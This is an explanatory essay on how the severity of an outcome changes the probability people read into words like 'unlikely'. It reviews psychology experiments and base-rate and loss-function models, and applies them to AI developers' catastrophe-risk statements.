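# How the severity of an AI catastrophe changes what people take its stated probability to mean

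## What does it mean to say that severity changes a stated probability?

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low", according to an external review by the evaluation group METR (2026). The phrase gives no number, so one reader may take it to mean a chance of one in a hundred and another a chance of one in a million, and the wording rules out neither. In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers could tell from the two phrases that the company's estimate had risen, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

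Psychologists have studied phrases such as "unlikely" since the 1960s. When two outcomes are equally common, people tend to take the same phrase to mean a higher probability for the worse one. This is called the severity effect, or severity bias by writers who regard it as an error. If it extends to AI, people take "unlikely" to mean a different probability when it describes human extinction than when it describes a delayed product launch. The experiments deal mostly with illnesses, drug side effects and the weather, so applying them to AI is an inference from other fields.

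### Terms

A verbal probability expression is a word or phrase that states how likely something is. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives "likely", "unlikely", "a chance" and "not certain" as examples, and "very low risk" is another. The communicator states the probability and the recipient interprets it. The communicator need not be the person who worked out the probability. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, list the people who assess an uncertainty separately from those who pass it on, who may be press officers or journalists.

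Some institutions try to fix the meaning of the words with a likelihood scale, a published table that assigns a numerical range to each expression. Teigen compares three, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO. Their lower halves are as follows:

| Expression | EFSA | IPCC (2010) | NATO (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% | 10–40% |
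| Very unlikely (NATO: highly unlikely) | 5–10% | 0–10% | less than 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% | no such step | no such step |
| Almost impossible (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 0–1% | 0–1% | no such step |

The tables give different ranges for the same words, and the climate panel has also changed its own range for "unlikely", which started at 10% in its 2001 report and at zero by 2010. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several earlier studies of human readers and finds that they take "unlikely" to mean about 20% and "very unlikely" to mean about 12%. The second figure is above the top of the range for "very unlikely" in all three tables. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic called it very unlikely that a gap in its safeguards had raised real-world risk. A climate scientist might have taken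 that to mean anything up to 10%, a European food-safety official between 5 and 10%, and the average member of the public about 12%.

None of the three scales subdivides the range below 1%, so each uses the same words for a chance of one in 200 and a chance of one in a million. That may do little harm when the subject is food additives or sea levels, but the difference could decide what a government does about a catastrophe affecting everyone.

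The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in general, such as the share of October days with snow in a given place. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, though definitions vary. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

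### What exactly is supposed to change

"Severity changes the probability" can describe several different things that happen between a communicator and a recipient, and people often run them together.

The recipient has to work out what number the communicator meant. Weber and Hilton (1990) studied this task in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*. Their participants read that a doctor had used a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. They then stated the probability they believed the doctor had in mind, not their own opinion of how likely the condition was.

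The communicator has the opposite task of choosing words for a known number. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, tested both tasks on 152 science undergraduates in Boston. Half played a television forecaster who accepted the National Weather Service's figure of 10% and chose one of the climate panel's seven expressions to describe it to viewers. The other half played viewers who heard "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose one of the panel's seven numerical ranges. Within each half, the forecast was about a hurricane that might strike near Boston for some students and early snow flurries for others.

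How likely a person thinks the event is differs from both of these. A recipient can understand that a company means one in a thousand and still believe the true figure is one in ten. Windschitl and Weber (1999) showed that a person's sense of how likely something is can change even when an expert has supplied the number. In one of their experiments, as Patt and Schrag describe it, every participant read the same expert estimate, that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to describe the chance in stronger terms, such as "somewhat unlikely", than those who thought it was Honolulu, who chose terms such as "quite unlikely". Windschitl and Weber treat these answers as reports of felt certainty, although the distinction is hard to draw here because a communicator also has to find a phrase for a known 30%. A p(doom)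 is also a judgment of this kind, since it states what someone believes rather than how they interpret someone else's words.

Finally, people may give a probability more or less weight in a decision. Patt and Schrag cite the finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people react much more strongly when a probability goes from 0 to 1% than from 36 to 37%. Someone who reacts this way may have read both numbers correctly. Severity also affects decisions in an ordinary way, because risk in the technical sense combines probability with consequence. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 both give an expected loss of $10,000. A person who would halt an AI project over a 1% chance of extinction, but not worry about a 1% chance of a power cut, has not misunderstood what 1% means.

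In the strict sense, the severity effect concerns only how people interpret and choose probability words. Let r(w, s, b) be the probability that a recipient takes the word w to mean when the outcome has severity s and base rate b. The claim about recipients is that r increases with s when w and b are fixed. The claim about communicators is that they choose a stronger word as s increases when the probability and base rate are fixed.

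A developer might call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" and mean 2%. If a regulator takes the word to mean 30% because the outcome is terrible, the regulator has misunderstood, and stating the number might help. If the regulator correctly understands 2% but finds that risk intolerable, the two disagree about policy, and better wording will not settle that.

### How loosely people read the words anyway

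People interpret probability words very differently for reasons unrelated to severity, and any effect of severity comes on top of that variation. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret probability words in health information. In the four studies that reported the range of individual answers, readings of "rare" ran from 0 to 80% and readings of "common" from 10 to 100%. A patient told that a side effect is "common" may therefore have a lower number in mind than another patient told that it is "rare". Averages varied less, with those for "rare" ranging from 7 to 21% across samples.

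People interpret expressions from outside medicine almost as inconsistently. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies of 35 expressions and found that, for 29 of them, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. They also cite an experiment in which readings of "likely" ranged from 50 to 95%. Readings of "possible" vary even more widely, from 17 to 89% with an average of 42%, according to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. Most of this variation is between people. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, report several studies in which each person's answers stayed fairly steady across occasions but differed greatly from other people's. Each person seems to have a large vocabulary of such phrases, with their own meanings for them. In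 one experiment, 20 participants used 111 distinct phrases to describe 11 probabilities.

Lay readers often misinterpret probability words on drug labels, even though regulators have defined them. Under European Commission guidelines, "rare" on a medicine's leaflet means a probability between 0.01 and 0.1%. In the review by Andreadis and colleagues, lay readers put it at about 10% on average, at least a hundred times too high. "Common" officially means 1 to 10%, but readers' estimates averaged about 59%. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% gave a number outside the official range.

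Still, the figure of 10% for "rare" probably overstates the gap between the label and the typical reader's interpretation. A probability cannot go below zero, so for words at the bottom of the scale, nearly every careless or eccentric answer raises the average. Vogel and colleagues found an average reading of 7% for "impossible", which is probably not what most people think the word means. The answer options also matter. One study in the review by Andreadis and colleagues offered 262 breast cancer patients only options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare", the lower edge of the official range. The reviewers left this result out of their averages because the patients could not choose anything above 1 in 100. It still suggests that some people who answer "10%" on an open scale mean "small" and have no firm view on how small.

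Communicators and recipients also consistently differ in the numbers they attach to probability words. In an experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, one participant saw a spinner and described the chances in words, and another used the description to bid on a gamble. The recipients generally assigned the words numbers closer to 50% than the communicators had intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found something similar when they compared readers' interpretations with the official scale of the US intelligence agencies. Readers put "almost no chance" higher than the scale does, and "almost certainly" lower. So recipients tend to read a low-probability word as a higher number than the communicator meant, even when nothing terrible is at stake. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 12% when an AI company meant 1%, that difference alone doesn't show a severity effect.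 The same person would also have to give the phrase a lower number when it describes a milder event that is equally common.

### Common events and rare ones

The last condition, "equally common", is needed because people read the same words as a higher number when they describe a more common kind of event. This is called the base-rate effect. For example, a "slight chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in London than in Madrid. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) is the standard demonstration and reports two experiments.

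In one study, Wallsten and colleagues gave medical statements to professional weather forecasters, whose vocabulary the US National Weather Service prescribes. In a rain forecast, "chance" may mean only 30, 40 or 50%. When "chance" described the possibility that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained and not broken, the forecasters read it as 39% on average. When it described severe, life-threatening effects of a flu shot, they read it as 18%. Years of using the word in its official sense had not fixed its meaning outside weather forecasts, and Budescu and Wallsten conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated".

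The other experiment used students and pairs of scenarios that differed only in the event's base rate, meaning how probable a separate group judged it to be beforehand. Students gave a higher number to "probable" snow in the mountains of North Carolina, for example, when the forecast was for December than when it was for October. Across nine expressions, the base rate shifted readings by more than 11 percentage points on average. The shift was large for words that express high probabilities, such as "likely", and middling ones, such as "possible", but much smaller for words that express low probabilities, such as "improbable".

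The readings looked like an average of the word's own meaning and the base rate:

reading = k × (meaning of the word alone) + (1 − k) × (base rate), with k between 0 and 1.

Suppose that "possible" means 40% by itself and that k is one half. The formula then gives a reading of 50% for an event with a base rate of 60%, and 25% for one with a base rate of 10%. Later work by Shapiro and Wallsten, described by Budescu and Wallsten, casts some doubt on the formula. When the same people judged both the base rates and the words, base rates still affected how the words were read, but the averaging looked like a by-product of pooling different individuals, few of whom used base rates at all for words that express low probabilities.

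The base rate matters here because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones. Sprains are common and fatal reactions to vaccines are not, so the forecasters' 39% and 18% differ in severity as well as in base rate, and the more severe event got the lower number. Such a comparison can hide a severity effect completely. In the invented figures, if severity adds five points to the reading of the rarer event, that reading rises from 25% to 30%, still far below the 50% for the common event. An experimenter who looked only at the totals would conclude that severity lowers the number. Weber and Hilton pointed out that this makes the two influences hard to separate in medicine. Budescu and Wallsten use the same point to explain why another group of researchers found lower readings for more severe outcomes. It may also explain why the review by Andreadis and colleagues found slightly lower readings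 of "rare" for severe events than for mild ones.

Developers mostly describe the probability of AI catastrophe with low-probability terms such as "unlikely" and "very low", for which the base-rate effect is weak. The rarity of catastrophes should therefore lower readers' interpretations of these terms less than it would lower their interpretation of "possible". Readers may also apply different base rates, because there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction to count. One reader might reason from the fact that it has never happened, and another from how often new technologies have caused accidents. An experiment on severity has to account for these differences, either by telling participants that the mild and severe outcomes are equally common or by measuring how common they think each one is. Weber and Hilton had participants judge both prevalence and severity, and traced shifts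 in meaning to each, though neither explained some strong effects of context.

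## Do people read a probability word as higher when the outcome is worse?

In the experiments that controlled for how rare the outcomes were, people read a probability word as modestly higher when the outcome was worse. Researchers who compared a mild outcome with a rarer severe one tended to find the reverse, so the results probably conflict less than they appear to.

### A slight chance of skin cancer

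Weber and Hilton found both patterns in one small study, in which participants interpreted a doctor's phrases about illnesses. The sample was 85 undergraduates, according to Andreadis and colleagues. Severity at first appeared to lower participants' estimates, since most took a "slight chance" of gastric disturbances to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of skin cancer.

*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) attributes this to base rates. Gastric disturbances are more common than skin cancer, and this difference masked an opposite effect of severity, which appeared among participants who thought they were equally likely to get either condition. They read "slight chance" as a higher probability when it described skin cancer.

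The averaging formula that fits the results of Wallsten and colleagues, in which the base rate has weight 1 − k, shows how easily rarity can hide severity. If severity adds something on top, then for the same word applied to a severe outcome and a mild one,

severe reading − mild reading = severity effect − (1 − k) × rarity gap,

where the rarity gap is the number of percentage points by which the severe outcome is less common. If k is one half and severity adds five points, a rarity gap of ten points hides the effect completely. With any wider gap, severity appears to lower the reading.

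Weber and Hilton's way of allowing for this gap has a weakness. People who think they are as likely to get skin cancer as an upset stomach are unusual. Some may dread cancer, and the dread could raise both their estimate of its base rate and the probability they think the doctor means. But an error in the other direction is at least as plausible. A participant may write down the same base rate for both conditions and still vaguely believe that cancer is rarer, which would lower the probability they think the doctor means for cancer. In that case the true effect of severity is larger than the one Weber and Hilton found.

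People can also read a probability word as higher when the outcome is more desirable, as in an experiment by Cohen and Wallsten (1991) that Weber cites. The effect may therefore depend on how much is at stake, regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad.

### Does the effect reverse for deadly outcomes?

According to Patt and Schrag, Weber and Hilton later told participants that the conditions were all equally common, and participants' readings then rose with severity up to a point but fell once the conditions became life-threatening. Participants gave cancer a lower number than conditions of intermediate severity. If the same pattern held for AI, people might read "unlikely" as a lower probability for extinction than for a serious but limited accident.

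Weber mentions no such drop. She writes that more severe outcomes led to higher readings after controlling for base rates, and her example of a severe outcome is skin cancer, for which Patt and Schrag report a drop. She also says the key comparison was among participants who already believed the base rates were equal, whereas Patt and Schrag say the experimenters told participants that the rates were equal.

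Both accounts could still be accurate. Suppose that, after adjusting for how rare each condition is, people read "slight chance" as 10% for gastric disturbances, 18% for a stomach ulcer and 14% for skin cancer. The reading for skin cancer would then be higher than for gastric disturbances, as Weber reports, but lower than for the ulcer, a condition of intermediate severity, as Patt and Schrag report. Weber's general statement would only omit the drop at the highest severity.

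Even a real fall in the readings might have little to do with severity. People who are told that a deadly disease is as common as warts may not fully believe it, and may still think the disease is rarer. This difference in perceived rarity is probably largest for the deadliest conditions, and at some point it could outweigh the severity effect and lower the readings. The same could happen with AI, since people are unlikely to accept a researcher's claim that extinction is as common as a software fault.

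The fall is too uncertain to rely on, because it rests on a secondhand description that one of the original experimenters does not repeat. It would be equally rash to assume that readings keep rising all the way to extinction, because the worst outcome in either account is cancer, which kills only the patient.

### A hurricane or a few snowflakes

In their own experiment with Boston students, Patt and Schrag found that people read a probability word as lower when the outcome was worse. The students read a forecast dated 8 September. In the severe version, a powerful hurricane near Bermuda might hit land near Boston, with winds of over 100 miles per hour and extensive flooding. In the mild version, a cold front might bring the city some snow flurries. Each of the four versions of the questionnaire had only 38 answers.

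The students playing television viewers most often took "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" to mean 1 to 10% for the hurricane and 10 to 33% for the flurries. Several chose less than 1% for the hurricane. These results appear to contradict the severity effect.

However, the two events may differ in rarity as well as severity. Boston gets snow every winter but seldom a devastating hurricane, and students who thought of the hurricane as rarer would have given it a lower number for that reason alone. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because snow in early September would also be extraordinary in Boston, and the questionnaire presented both events as departures from the usual weather. Students were not asked how common they thought each event was, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from rarity.

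The answer options also make the size of the difference hard to judge. The two most popular ranges meet at 10%, so a student whose reading moved from 11% to 9% would have changed category. The students treated the two forecasts differently, but the gap between their readings could be anything from a couple of points to twenty or more.

Patt and Schrag's own explanation is that forecasters exaggerate the likelihood of dangerous events, and that viewers expect this and correct for it. The other half of their experiment, in which students played forecasters and had to describe a probability of 10%, seems to support them. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both the hurricane and the flurries, but more students chose strong expressions such as "medium likelihood" for the hurricane.

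Rarity could also explain that result. Suppose viewers give equal weight to the word and to the base rate, and the forecaster wants them to arrive at 10%. The forecaster needs a word that means 5% by itself if viewers think such events happen 15% of the time, but one that means 19% if they think such events happen only 1% of the time. A forecaster who understands this would use stronger language for a rare event even if it were harmless. The result is therefore consistent with exaggeration and correction, but also with severity having no effect on anyone.

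The direction of the effect matters in practice. In an example from Patt and Schrag, a hurricane has a 10% chance of striking and would cause $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is $1 million. People who read the forecast as 5% expect to lose only half as much. They may also read a 10% chance of flurries as 15%, but this adds just $500 to the expected loss because flurries would cause only $10,000 of damage. A likelihood scale that ignores severity will lead people to prepare too little for disasters if they read the same word as a lower number for worse events, and too much if they read it as a higher one.

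### Headaches, blindness and side effects

Medical studies make similar comparisons and have the same difficulty. Fischer and Jungermann (1996), in *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness*, asked whether "rarely" means the same thing in different medical contexts. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, cite the study as showing that people read probability words as higher for more severe conditions, but other psychologists cite it as showing that people read them as lower.

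The two conditions in the title, headaches and blindness, may explain how both descriptions of the study arose. Headaches are far more common than blindness, so a direct comparison would probably show that people read "rarely" as a higher probability for headaches. A comparison that allowed for base rates might show the reverse. This explanation is a guess, and the study should not count as evidence for either side until someone settles what it found.

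The largest body of data on mild and severe outcomes comes from the review by Andreadis and colleagues. Studies that compared mild with severe side effects of medicines include one with 268 students, another with 360 adults recruited in public places, and an online survey of 1,003 adults in England. The reviewers pooled the average readings for two words, with three studies behind each figure:

| Expression | Mild event | Severe event |
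|---|---|---|
| Rare | 14.1% (95% confidence interval 7.9–20.4) | 10.1% (5.5–14.7) |
| Common | 50.5% (45.6–55.3) | 43.1% (40.3–45.9) |

People took both words to mean a lower probability when the event was severe. The difference for "rare" could easily be chance, since the two confidence intervals mostly overlap. The difference for "common" is probably real, since the sample averages for severe events (41.9 to 45.6%) were all below those for mild events (48 to 58%).

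These figures do not refute the severity effect, because the pooled comparison did not control for base rates. Most people know that medicines cause nausea more often than liver failure. When a severe side effect is described as "common", they may therefore take it to mean common for a severe side effect.

If people give the word and the base rate equal weight, and severity has no effect, the seven-point difference for "common" requires them to believe that mild side effects are about 15 points more common than severe ones. If severity raises readings by five points, the gap has to be about 25 points. People may well believe in a gap of either size, but without their estimates this remains an assumption. The data fit a modest severity effect hidden by rarity just as well as they fit no severity effect.

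### One event with different consequences

A better experiment compares outcomes that are equally common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert chose deafness and insomnia, which have similar prevalence in France, and their 810 participants read "possibly" as about eight percentage points higher for deafness. Such pairs are hard to find, and official prevalence may differ from what participants believe, since many people have met more bad sleepers than deaf people.

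Severity and base rate are hard to separate outside medicine too. Villejoubert, Almond and Alison (2009), in *Interpreting claims in offender profiles*, examined probability phrases in the descriptions that profilers give police of an unknown criminal. They considered base rates together with how dangerous the offender seemed, which corresponds to severity in the medical experiments. A profiler might write that an offender "probably" owns a car or "probably" carries a weapon. Carrying a weapon is more alarming but also less common, so if people read "probably" differently in the two claims, the difference could come from severity or base rate.

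In *Communicating environmental risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) separated how severe an event is from how common it is by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. In one scenario, the event threatened an island that was flat in one version and protected by cliffs in the other. The island's shape affects how much harm the event does, but not how often it happens. If people read the same probability expression as a higher number for the flat island, they cannot be responding to a difference in how common the event is.

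This test is cleaner than adjusting for base rates afterwards because it does not rely on participants' own estimates of those rates. It also uses only one event, so participants do not have to be told that two different events are equally common, which they may not believe.

Harris and Corner ran three experiments, starting with the island scenario and then using scenarios about nanoparticles and nuclear transport. In all three experiments, participants took the probability expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences were worse.

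The design depends on people separating the event from the damage it causes. Someone who reads that a flood is "unlikely" might instead answer with the probability that the flood ruins the island. That probability is higher on flat land, so their answer would be higher there even if they took the word to mean the same thing. This confusion could explain part of the effect. It is less of a concern for the comparison between deafness and insomnia, where the condition is itself the harm, and that comparison shows an effect in the same direction.

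Three ways of separating severity from rarity agree that people read a probability word as higher when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton allowed for participants' own estimates of base rates, Bonnefon and Villejoubert chose medical conditions of similar prevalence, and Harris and Corner held the event constant. The hurricane experiment and the pooled data on side effects show the opposite, but neither used any of these controls. Both sets of results would make sense if severity raises readings a little and rarity lowers them by more.

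### How much severity matters beside other differences

In the comparison of deafness with insomnia, severity changed the average reading by about eight points, which is small next to the disagreement between readers. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average, was more than 30 points for each condition. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person's reading for deafness will be higher than another person's reading for insomnia about 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 if severity made no difference.

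The choice of probability word also affects people's estimates more than the severity of the outcome does. In the averages pooled by Andreadis and colleagues, people read "possible" as 43%, "likely" as 72% and "very likely" as 84%. Replacing "possible" with "likely" raises the average estimate by about 29 points, and adding "very" raises it by another 12. Making the outcome much worse has a somewhat smaller effect than adding "very".

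The severity effect still matters in a large group. Some people read a probability word as unusually high and others as unusually low, but these differences largely cancel out in an average. With a standard deviation of 32 points, the average of 1,000 people's readings would be accurate to within about two points. A severity effect shifts the whole group in the same direction, so it remains in the average however many people take part. A consistent shift of eight points is considerable for a poll or a warning addressed to a whole country.

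The effect of severity may also be noticeable to one person comparing two risks, since each person reads a probability word fairly consistently. Someone who always reads "unlikely" as about 10% for everyday matters and 18% for a disaster has nearly doubled the number, even though both figures are well within the range other people give.

No participant in these experiments judged a statement about AI. The closest scenarios are probably Harris and Corner's on nanoparticles and nuclear transport, which also concern the dangers of a technology, but a release of nuclear material is a far smaller disaster than extinction. For AI catastrophe, these experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

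The size of this effect is especially hard to extrapolate to very low probabilities. When people take "possibly" to mean 59% for a mild condition, adding eight points raises their reading by about a seventh. Adding eight points to a reading of 1% would raise it to 9%. Severity might instead raise every reading by the same proportion, in which case 1% would become a little over 1.1%. If a developer describes the risk of catastrophe as "very low", an eight-point increase would mean a serious misunderstanding, but a proportional increase would hardly matter.

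## Why would severity change what a word means?

Whether severity adds points to the probability people infer or multiplies it depends on why they respond to severity. They may think a speaker is hedging bad news to be polite, or they may lean towards the mistake that would harm them less. A frightening outcome may also feel more likely because it is vivid or upsetting, although the evidence for that is weaker.

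### A doctor softening bad news

Someone who tells a colleague "you may have misread the figures" is often quite sure that the colleague did, and says "may" to make the criticism easier to take. Bonnefon and Villejoubert think people hear a doctor's "possibly" the same way when the diagnosis is bad. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-esteem that people try to protect in public, both their own and other people's. Face management here means using a hedge to soften bad news rather than to express doubt. It seems to be common. They cite a count of probability terms used by American English speakers, in which 39% served this purpose.

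A tactful "possibly" implies a high probability, because the speaker believes the bad news and is only trying to soften it. Worse news calls for more tact, so more people should assume a doctor is being tactful about deafness than about insomnia. The average probability people infer is then higher for deafness, even if severity doesn't change what "possibly" means to those who take it as an expression of doubt.

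Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested this with the 810 people who compared deafness with insomnia. Each participant rated how well every probability from 10 to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers took the best-rated value as that person's reading. Participants then said whether the doctor had chosen the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully. For deafness, 60% said he was being tactful, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. The average readings, with the number of people in brackets, were:

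| Condition | Doctor was unsure | Doctor was tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% (669) | 71% (141) | 59% (810) |
| Deafness | 55% (324) | 74% (486) | 67% (810) |

Each overall average is a mixture of the two groups' readings:

deafness: 0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 74% ≈ 66%

insomnia: 0.826 × 57% + 0.174 × 71% ≈ 59%

The 66% differs from the reported 67% only because of rounding. If 60% of people had also thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, and each group's reading of the word had stayed the same, the average for insomnia would have been about 65%. So roughly six of the seven points between the conditions arise because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and hardly any because the word's meaning changed for either group. The severity effect disappeared among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times, who read "possibly"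 as 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

The figures fit the explanation well, but they don't show that hearing "possibly" as tactful caused the higher readings. Participants answered the question about tact after giving their numbers, and some may have chosen "tactful" to make sense of a high number. The 295 also sorted themselves into their group. Someone who gives both conditions the same number has no reason to explain the two statements differently, so their matching explanations may be a result of the missing severity effect rather than its cause. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also removed 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. If face management is the cause, those people should have read "possibly" as a higher probability for insomnia than for deafness, and it would have been useful to know whether they did.

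The correction makes sense only if speakers soften bad news by choosing weaker words. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, gave 132 American adults two pieces of bad news to pass on to a friend, each with a probability of exactly 50%. The friend's second-hand car might break down, and the friend's shares might lose value. Participants picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were tact or fear of being wrong. Across both stories, tactful speakers understated the risk in 39% of their answers, compared with 10% for speakers who only wanted to inform.

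However, tactful speakers also overstated the risk in 32% of their answers, so a listener who knows that a speaker is being tactful has some reason to adjust the number upwards but will often be wrong to do so. Sirota and Juanchich did not compare mild outcomes with severe ones either, so their results show that people use hedges tactfully, but not that they do so more when the news is worse.

*Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad* casts more doubt on the idea that people hedge to soften bad news. In this 2023 study, people who had to break bad news signalled their reluctance with what linguists call dispreferred markers, such as a pause or an opening "well", but did not add explicit hedges. A second group of participants rated the messages, and the markers did not change what they thought the messages meant. If most people break bad news like this, patients have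 less reason to suspect that "possibly" was chosen to soften the news.

A bigger difficulty is that people who issue warnings often have no particular person's feelings to protect. Harris and Corner's experiment used an official forecast of sea level, and people still gave higher readings for the flat island than for the one with cliffs. Defenders of the explanation can reply that officials also protect their own face. An agency might say "unlikely" when it privately thinks "fairly likely", because it fears looking foolish if nothing happens, and readers might allow for this. But readers can just as easily suspect an agency of exaggerating so that nobody can blame it for a disaster. Patt and Schrag explained their lower readings for the hurricane this way. Face management therefore explains a conversation between doctor and patient much better than it explains a public report, where the direction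 of the correction depends on which motive readers suspect.

### Leaning towards the cheaper mistake

Weber offers an explanation that doesn't assume the speaker is being polite. A patient who hears "slight chance" has to guess what number it means, and may guess too low or too high. If the condition is skin cancer, guessing too low could mean missing life-saving check-ups, while guessing too high means some needless monitoring and then relief. Weber calls this an asymmetric loss function, meaning that errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. For a cold, the two errors do about equal harm, so the patient has no reason to lean either way.

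How far should a sensible person lean? Let p be the probability that the speaker meant and r the number that the recipient settles on. Suppose that each percentage point by which r is too low costs c_under, and each point by which it is too high costs c_over. Raising r slightly makes matters worse if p is below r and better if p is above it. The best r is the point where these two effects balance:

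c_over × (chance that p is below r) = c_under × (chance that p is above r)

Since the two chances add up to one, this gives

chance that p is below r = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, the best reading is the median, the value that p is equally likely to fall above or below. If guessing too low is four times as bad, the best reading is the value that p has an 80% chance of falling below. Suppose a recipient thinks "unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 33%, with every value equally likely. The best reading is then 16.5% in the first case and 26.4% in the second.

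A modest imbalance would produce an effect as large as the one for deafness. Suppose a patient thinks that "possibly" could mean anything within a range 40 points wide. Their guess would be eight points above the middle of that range if guessing too low were only about 2.3 times as bad as guessing too high.

The formula also applies to very low probabilities. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 10%, the same four-to-one imbalance raises the best reading from 5% to 8%. That increase is three percentage points instead of ten, but it again makes the reading 1.6 times as high. So when the possible meanings are spread evenly upwards from zero, severity multiplies the reading rather than adding a fixed number of points.

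The rise can be much larger if the recipient has little idea how small the probability is. Someone might think that "very low" could mean anything from one in a million to one in a hundred, with each tenfold step equally likely. The best reading is then one in 10,000 if guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, and about one in 630 if it is four times as bad. That is about a sixteenfold rise, whereas the same imbalance raised the reading of "unlikely" by 60%, because "very low" covers a much wider range of probabilities. But the imbalance can't push a reading outside the range that the recipient thought possible. If someone reads "unlikely" as 50% because the outcome is terrible, but would never otherwise have thought that the word could mean more than 33%, something else must explain the reading.

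People shade their estimates like this in other tasks. Weber describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner in which participants saw several estimates of a used car's value and judged its true value. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. In Weber's worked example, a mechanic values a Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. A person who trusts the mechanic more would put the value at $2,150 with nothing at stake, $2,025 as a buyer and $2,275 as a seller. The person has the same information each time, but their role changes which mistake would cost them more.

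### Poisoned apples and falling bombs

The most direct test of this idea used pictures instead of words. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, showed participants a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree in an orchard, and asked them to estimate the chance that a farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and others that they were only sour, but everyone saw the same grids. In three experiments, the estimates were higher when the apples were poisonous. On one grid in the first two experiments, fewer than 5% of the trees were bad. Participants who read about sour apples estimated the chance at 13% on average, and those who read about poisonous apples gave a higher average estimate.

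Politeness cannot explain this result, because the participants had no hedge to interpret. The effect was small, though. Severity accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's estimates in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third, which had the most participants.

Two further experiments with a different story found no effect. A bomber running out of fuel had to release its bomb, which would fall either into a river or on land. The land was a crowded city for some participants and empty fields for others, and the estimates hardly differed. Harris attributes the difference between the two stories to whether the estimate could affect a decision. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, so a wrong estimate might lead to her death, whereas nobody could do anything more about the bomb, so a wrong estimate would do no harm, however terrible the outcome.

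He then varied whether anyone could act on the estimate. In one experiment the apples were poisonous for all 192 participants. Some read that the farmer wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, and others read that no feasible precautions remained. Estimates were higher when the farmer could still act, except on the grid where nearly every tree was poisonous. In another experiment, debris from training flights might fall on a town or on wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when only one site was available. This last result is weaker than it seems, because the overall test of whether control changed the size of the severity effect was not statistically significant. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) published five of these experiments in *Estimating the probability of negative events* and concluded that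 severity distorts probability estimates only through the consequences of getting them wrong.

The orchard experiments concern how likely people think an event is, not what they think a speaker means, but Harris applies the idea to words too. By his account, severity reliably raised the probability people took a word to mean in only four of the scenarios Weber and Hilton used. In those four, the severe event was a life-threatening side effect of a flu shot that the patient was still considering. In the scenarios Weber and Hilton wrote themselves, a doctor at an annual check-up only made a prediction, such as a slight chance of an ulcer in the next year, and the patient had nothing to decide.

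The deafness experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The doctor said that the patient would "possibly" become deaf soon and mentioned no treatment or choice, yet participants still took the word to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia. They may have imagined seeing a specialist about deafness, but they could also have imagined treating insomnia, so imagined treatment may not explain the difference.

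A more basic problem is that people answering a questionnaire lose nothing by guessing too low. They don't have the disease, and the researchers asked only what the doctor thought. If a tendency to guess high explains their answers, it must be a habit they carry over from situations where guessing too low could harm them.

### Dread, imagination and arousal

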